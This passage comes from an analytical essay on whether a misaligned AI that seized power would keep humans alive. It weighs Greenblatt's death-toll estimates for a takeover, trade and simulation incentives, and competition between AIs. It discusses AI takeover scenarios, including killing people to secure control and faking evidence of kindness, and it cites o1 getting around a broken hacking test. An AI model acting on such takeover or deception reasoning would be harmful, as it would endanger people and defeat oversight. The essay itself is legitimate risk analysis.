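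During the exchange, Soares conceded that there might be at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random misaligned AI would keep humans alive and change them to suit itself. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the supplement, he and Yudkowsky still call it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, which doesn't mean that a miraculous rescue is impossible.

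### Evidence from today's AI systems

Developers train today's language models to imitate human writing, then reward them for being helpful and harmless. Some commenters think this makes an AI likely to be slightly kind even if developers otherwise fail at alignment. One describes current models as really nice and somewhat naive, like the world's smartest twelve-year-old.

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. It may act that way for many reasons, and some would stop applying once it had the power to reshape the world. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) makes the related argument that the greatest danger comes from future systems that would differ systematically from today's language models, even if they came out of the same research.

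One researcher who is worried about such systems accepts that current models are basically fine, which he attributes mostly to their imitating humans. He expects an AI that learns mainly by pursuing rewards to be indifferent even if nothing goes wrong, just as he doesn't care whether a tree has an even or odd number of leaves.

If he is right, the niceness of today's models is weak evidence of how a superintelligence trained in a very different way would behave. But this doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which doesn't depend on today's models. Nobody has observed an AI that could take the whole universe and was deciding whether to leave humans a planet.

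### What the $77 comparison is about

In a 2024 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He is mainly replying to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big, though the essay may look like a reply to Christiano. He answers that leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would leave an AI with slightly less for its other goals, so it won't do this unless it has some reason to.

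In a later addition, Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Likewise, an AI that wanted to keep humans alive wouldn't need a large solar system, since a small part of the sunlight falling on Earth would be enough. Yudkowsky and Christiano thus agree that the solar system's size wouldn't protect humans unless the AI had some concern for them, but they disagree about how likely that concern is.

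The comparison with Arnault would be misleading as evidence about slight concern. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, so even a fairly generous billionaire has to refuse most strangers. An AI that leaves Earth its sunlight wouldn't have to do the same for billions of other planets, unless inhabited planets are very common.

Yudkowsky also considers whether humans could earn their sunlight by working. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, without trade, one country needs 26 hours to make its hot dogs and buns, and another needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45. But this result assumes that both countries keep existing. Instead of trading, an AI can replace the people and use their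 sunlight itself, and it would be odd if humans were the most productive use of that light. The towns on the second planet would have the same trouble selling anything to the builders.

Some people hope that an AI would be too easygoing to want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more driven systems because those can solve harder problems. His example of such drive is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and make it output the answer. And an easygoing AI would not stop a company from building a more ambitious one later.

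### Greenblatt's estimates

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave numerical estimates for the dispute, which he describes as rough guesses about a very speculative subject. For all of them, he assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He counts people as dead if AIs scan their brains or drastically alter them in ways they wouldn't accept on reflection.

He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from kindness or because someone paid them, and an 80% chance that a small motive would protect people from industrial growth. Multiplying the two gives about 70%. He also allows a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to humans, and some chance that they wouldn't want to expand quickly. With these adjustments, he estimates a 25%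 chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AIs that actively want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The seizure of power itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if growth doesn't cause extinction |
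| All causes | About 25% | About half of all people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 26 percentage points, bringing the expected death toll to about half of all people.

A slight motive to spare humans does little to prevent deaths during a takeover, because the AI may gain much more by killing people then than it would afterwards. If killing everyone raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, it would gain a hundredth of everything on average, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. One commenter thought an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have good reason to release a deadly virus, since people might otherwise launch missiles or build a rival AI. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless.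 An AI might also need human allies, or gain power so gradually that mass killing would only provoke resistance.

Soares welcomed what he saw as their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans, at best, as something like zoo animals. He still expected weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and doubted that such preferences would favour existing people most.

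Another commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, counting both kindness and payment. Only 1% of this was for concern left over from training. He thought that if developers could make an AI value real humans, they would probably also have prevented the takeover. Otherwise he expected something like crude simulated humans who praised the AI all day. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12%, small motives save people from industrial growth only about 10% of the time. The two therefore disagree mostly about whether the AI would have any motive to spare humans, not about how little it would lose by doing so.

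A critic writing in 2026 objected to a different part of the reasoning: he expects either few deaths or the deaths of nearly everyone, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back. They would either win or give the AI a reason to kill everyone. He adds that failing hospitals, power grids and armies would make survivors much more vulnerable, and that a rogue AI may act irrationally instead of carefully weighing human lives against galaxies. His numbers imply that about 89% of people would die on average after a takeover.

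### Payment from outsiders

An AI with no kindness might still spare humans if someone gave it something in return. This would work even on an AI with linear returns, because it would only have to receive more than it gave up. A commenter asked Greenblatt how much of his 85% came from such trades, and he guessed 60%, with the other 40% from kindness, though he wasn't sure.

The simplest buyer would be an alien civilization that the AI met while expanding. In Hanson and colleagues' model, that meeting could be hundreds of millions of years away, so the AI might scan people's brains, store the records and sell them later. Soares thinks this is possible but notes that most people would call it death. If the buyers cared whether humans had stayed alive in the meantime, the AI would need to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks this would take little more than scanning them, because the AI would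 have to pause its growth briefly either to scan people or to move them into shelters.

The sceptical commenter put the chance that AIs would spare humans because of trade with aliens at 5–10%. He thought the aliens would have to regret the loss of humans in particular so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. Greenblatt replied to the general worry in his notes, saying that most civilizations may have better uses for their wealth, but a tiny fraction of them could be enough if each spent a noticeable share.

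In other proposals, the AI spares humans in exchange for something from parties it never meets. In acausal trade, two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Civilizations that succeeded in aligning their AIs could also run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and reward it for treating them kindly. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a simulation, and that its reward would be 1% of a universe. It then gains an average of a hundred-millionth of a universe by sparing humans. If sparing them takes a billionth of a universe, the gain is ten times the loss.

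But that calculation depends on who, if anyone, is running the simulation, and its makers might reward ruthless AIs instead. Habryka also noted that if the reward comes from humans who aligned their AI, humans must have some chance of succeeding at alignment. The sceptical commenter gave only 1% to a reward from surviving humans in other branches of reality, because he expected them to be too rare to have much to offer.

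An AI might also spare humans to impress civilizations it expected to meet. If it had killed its creators, powerful civilizations might consider it dangerous and refuse to cooperate. But keeping humans alive takes so few resources that doing so may be weak evidence of good character. The AI could also fake the evidence or force people to look happy, as a defender of the argument acknowledged.

### Whether competition removes kindness

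Some commenters accept that early AIs might have a little kindness but doubt that it would last. AIs would build other AIs, and those best at gathering resources would make the most successors. After many generations, the surviving AIs might no longer have any concern for humans, even if nobody had deliberately removed it.

How quickly this happens depends on how much kindness slows growth. Suppose a kind AI falls behind its rivals by one part in a billion each time their industry doubles. After a thousand doublings, far more than the reachable universe has room for, it would be only about a millionth behind. Christiano therefore considers the pressure against very slight kindness trivial.

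A pause at the start would reduce a kind AI's share of the universe if a rival kept growing. If two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month and the kind one stops for a month to move people into shelters, it will be half its rival's size. If they then grow at the same rate until they have divided everything, the kind AI will end up with a third of the universe instead of half, a loss of one sixth. This is much more than the billionth that Greenblatt calculates for AIs as a group, because most of what the kind AI loses goes to its rival.

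AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, or one could get so far ahead that it had no serious rivals. A patient AI could also compete ruthlessly at first and act on its kindness later. That would be too late for humans who died at the start, but it could still help inhabited planets the ships hadn't reached.

### Humans with an AI, aliens with humans

The two cases share the same basic arithmetic, but they differ on most of the points that would decide what happens.

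| Question | Humans at the mercy of an AI | Aliens at the mercy of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone observed the concern? | No, only kind behaviour by much weaker AIs | Yes, mostly towards other humans and animals |
| Who has the power? | AIs that have taken it from humans | Humans, with AIs that follow their wishes |
| Does killing help to win power? | It may | No, though it may help to keep it |
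| Do the victims live at the launch site? | Yes | No, unless life turns up very close to home |
| Would outsiders pay? | Perhaps aliens, or parties the AI never meets | Human altruists could, and perhaps other civilizations |

Greenblatt's categories help show how much better the aliens' position is than that of humans facing an AI. Nobody has to kill the aliens to seize control of human civilization, so most deaths of the kind he attributes to takeover wouldn't occur. The builders already have other stars, so they can spare the aliens' towns without delaying everything else. Competition between owners would also discourage kindness less, because going around a distant planet hardly slows anyone down. But neglect, hostility and fear of a growing civilization could still be fatal.

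There is also little doubt that humans have some concern for others. Foreign aid and donations are direct evidence of the human motives that matter to the towns, though they aren't evidence about an AI's motives. One can therefore consistently trust humans to spare aliens while doubting that an AI would spare humans, without believing that only humans matter. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly reject the view that AIs are bad and humans good.

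However, someone can consistently trust humans while doubting AI kindness if their reason is that training may produce no concern at all. If they instead think that stronger preferences nearly always distort weak concern, they should worry about the towns too. Soares is consistent, since he expects humans to reshape young aliens as well.

Several of the arguments against trusting AI also largely apply to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think people overlook how badly a wish can go wrong because they are used to dealing with other humans, who share most of their values. The townsfolk might share few values with the builders. One commenter argued that people learned to care well for each other over thousands of years because those who received bad care pushed back, which the townsfolk couldn't do. Yudkowsky also warns against concluding that an unambitious person has no wish to rule the universe,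 since nobody has ever offered it to him. Nobody has offered humans an inhabited planet to take apart either, so the fact that they have never destroyed one is weak evidence that they would spare one.

The inference from humans to AIs is even weaker. If humans did spare the towns, this would show that a powerful mind can act on slight kindness, but not that an AI would have any. Christiano's argument from messy minds gives some reason to expect that an AI would, though anyone it persuades about AIs should be even more confident about humans.

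If a misaligned AI took over but left humans alive, the towns might still be in danger, depending on why it spared humans. An AI that cared about existing weak agents in general would have the same reason to leave the towns' planet alone. But if it had spared humans only because they featured heavily in its training, or because someone had given it something in return, it could keep Earth safe for billions of years and still take the second planet apart.
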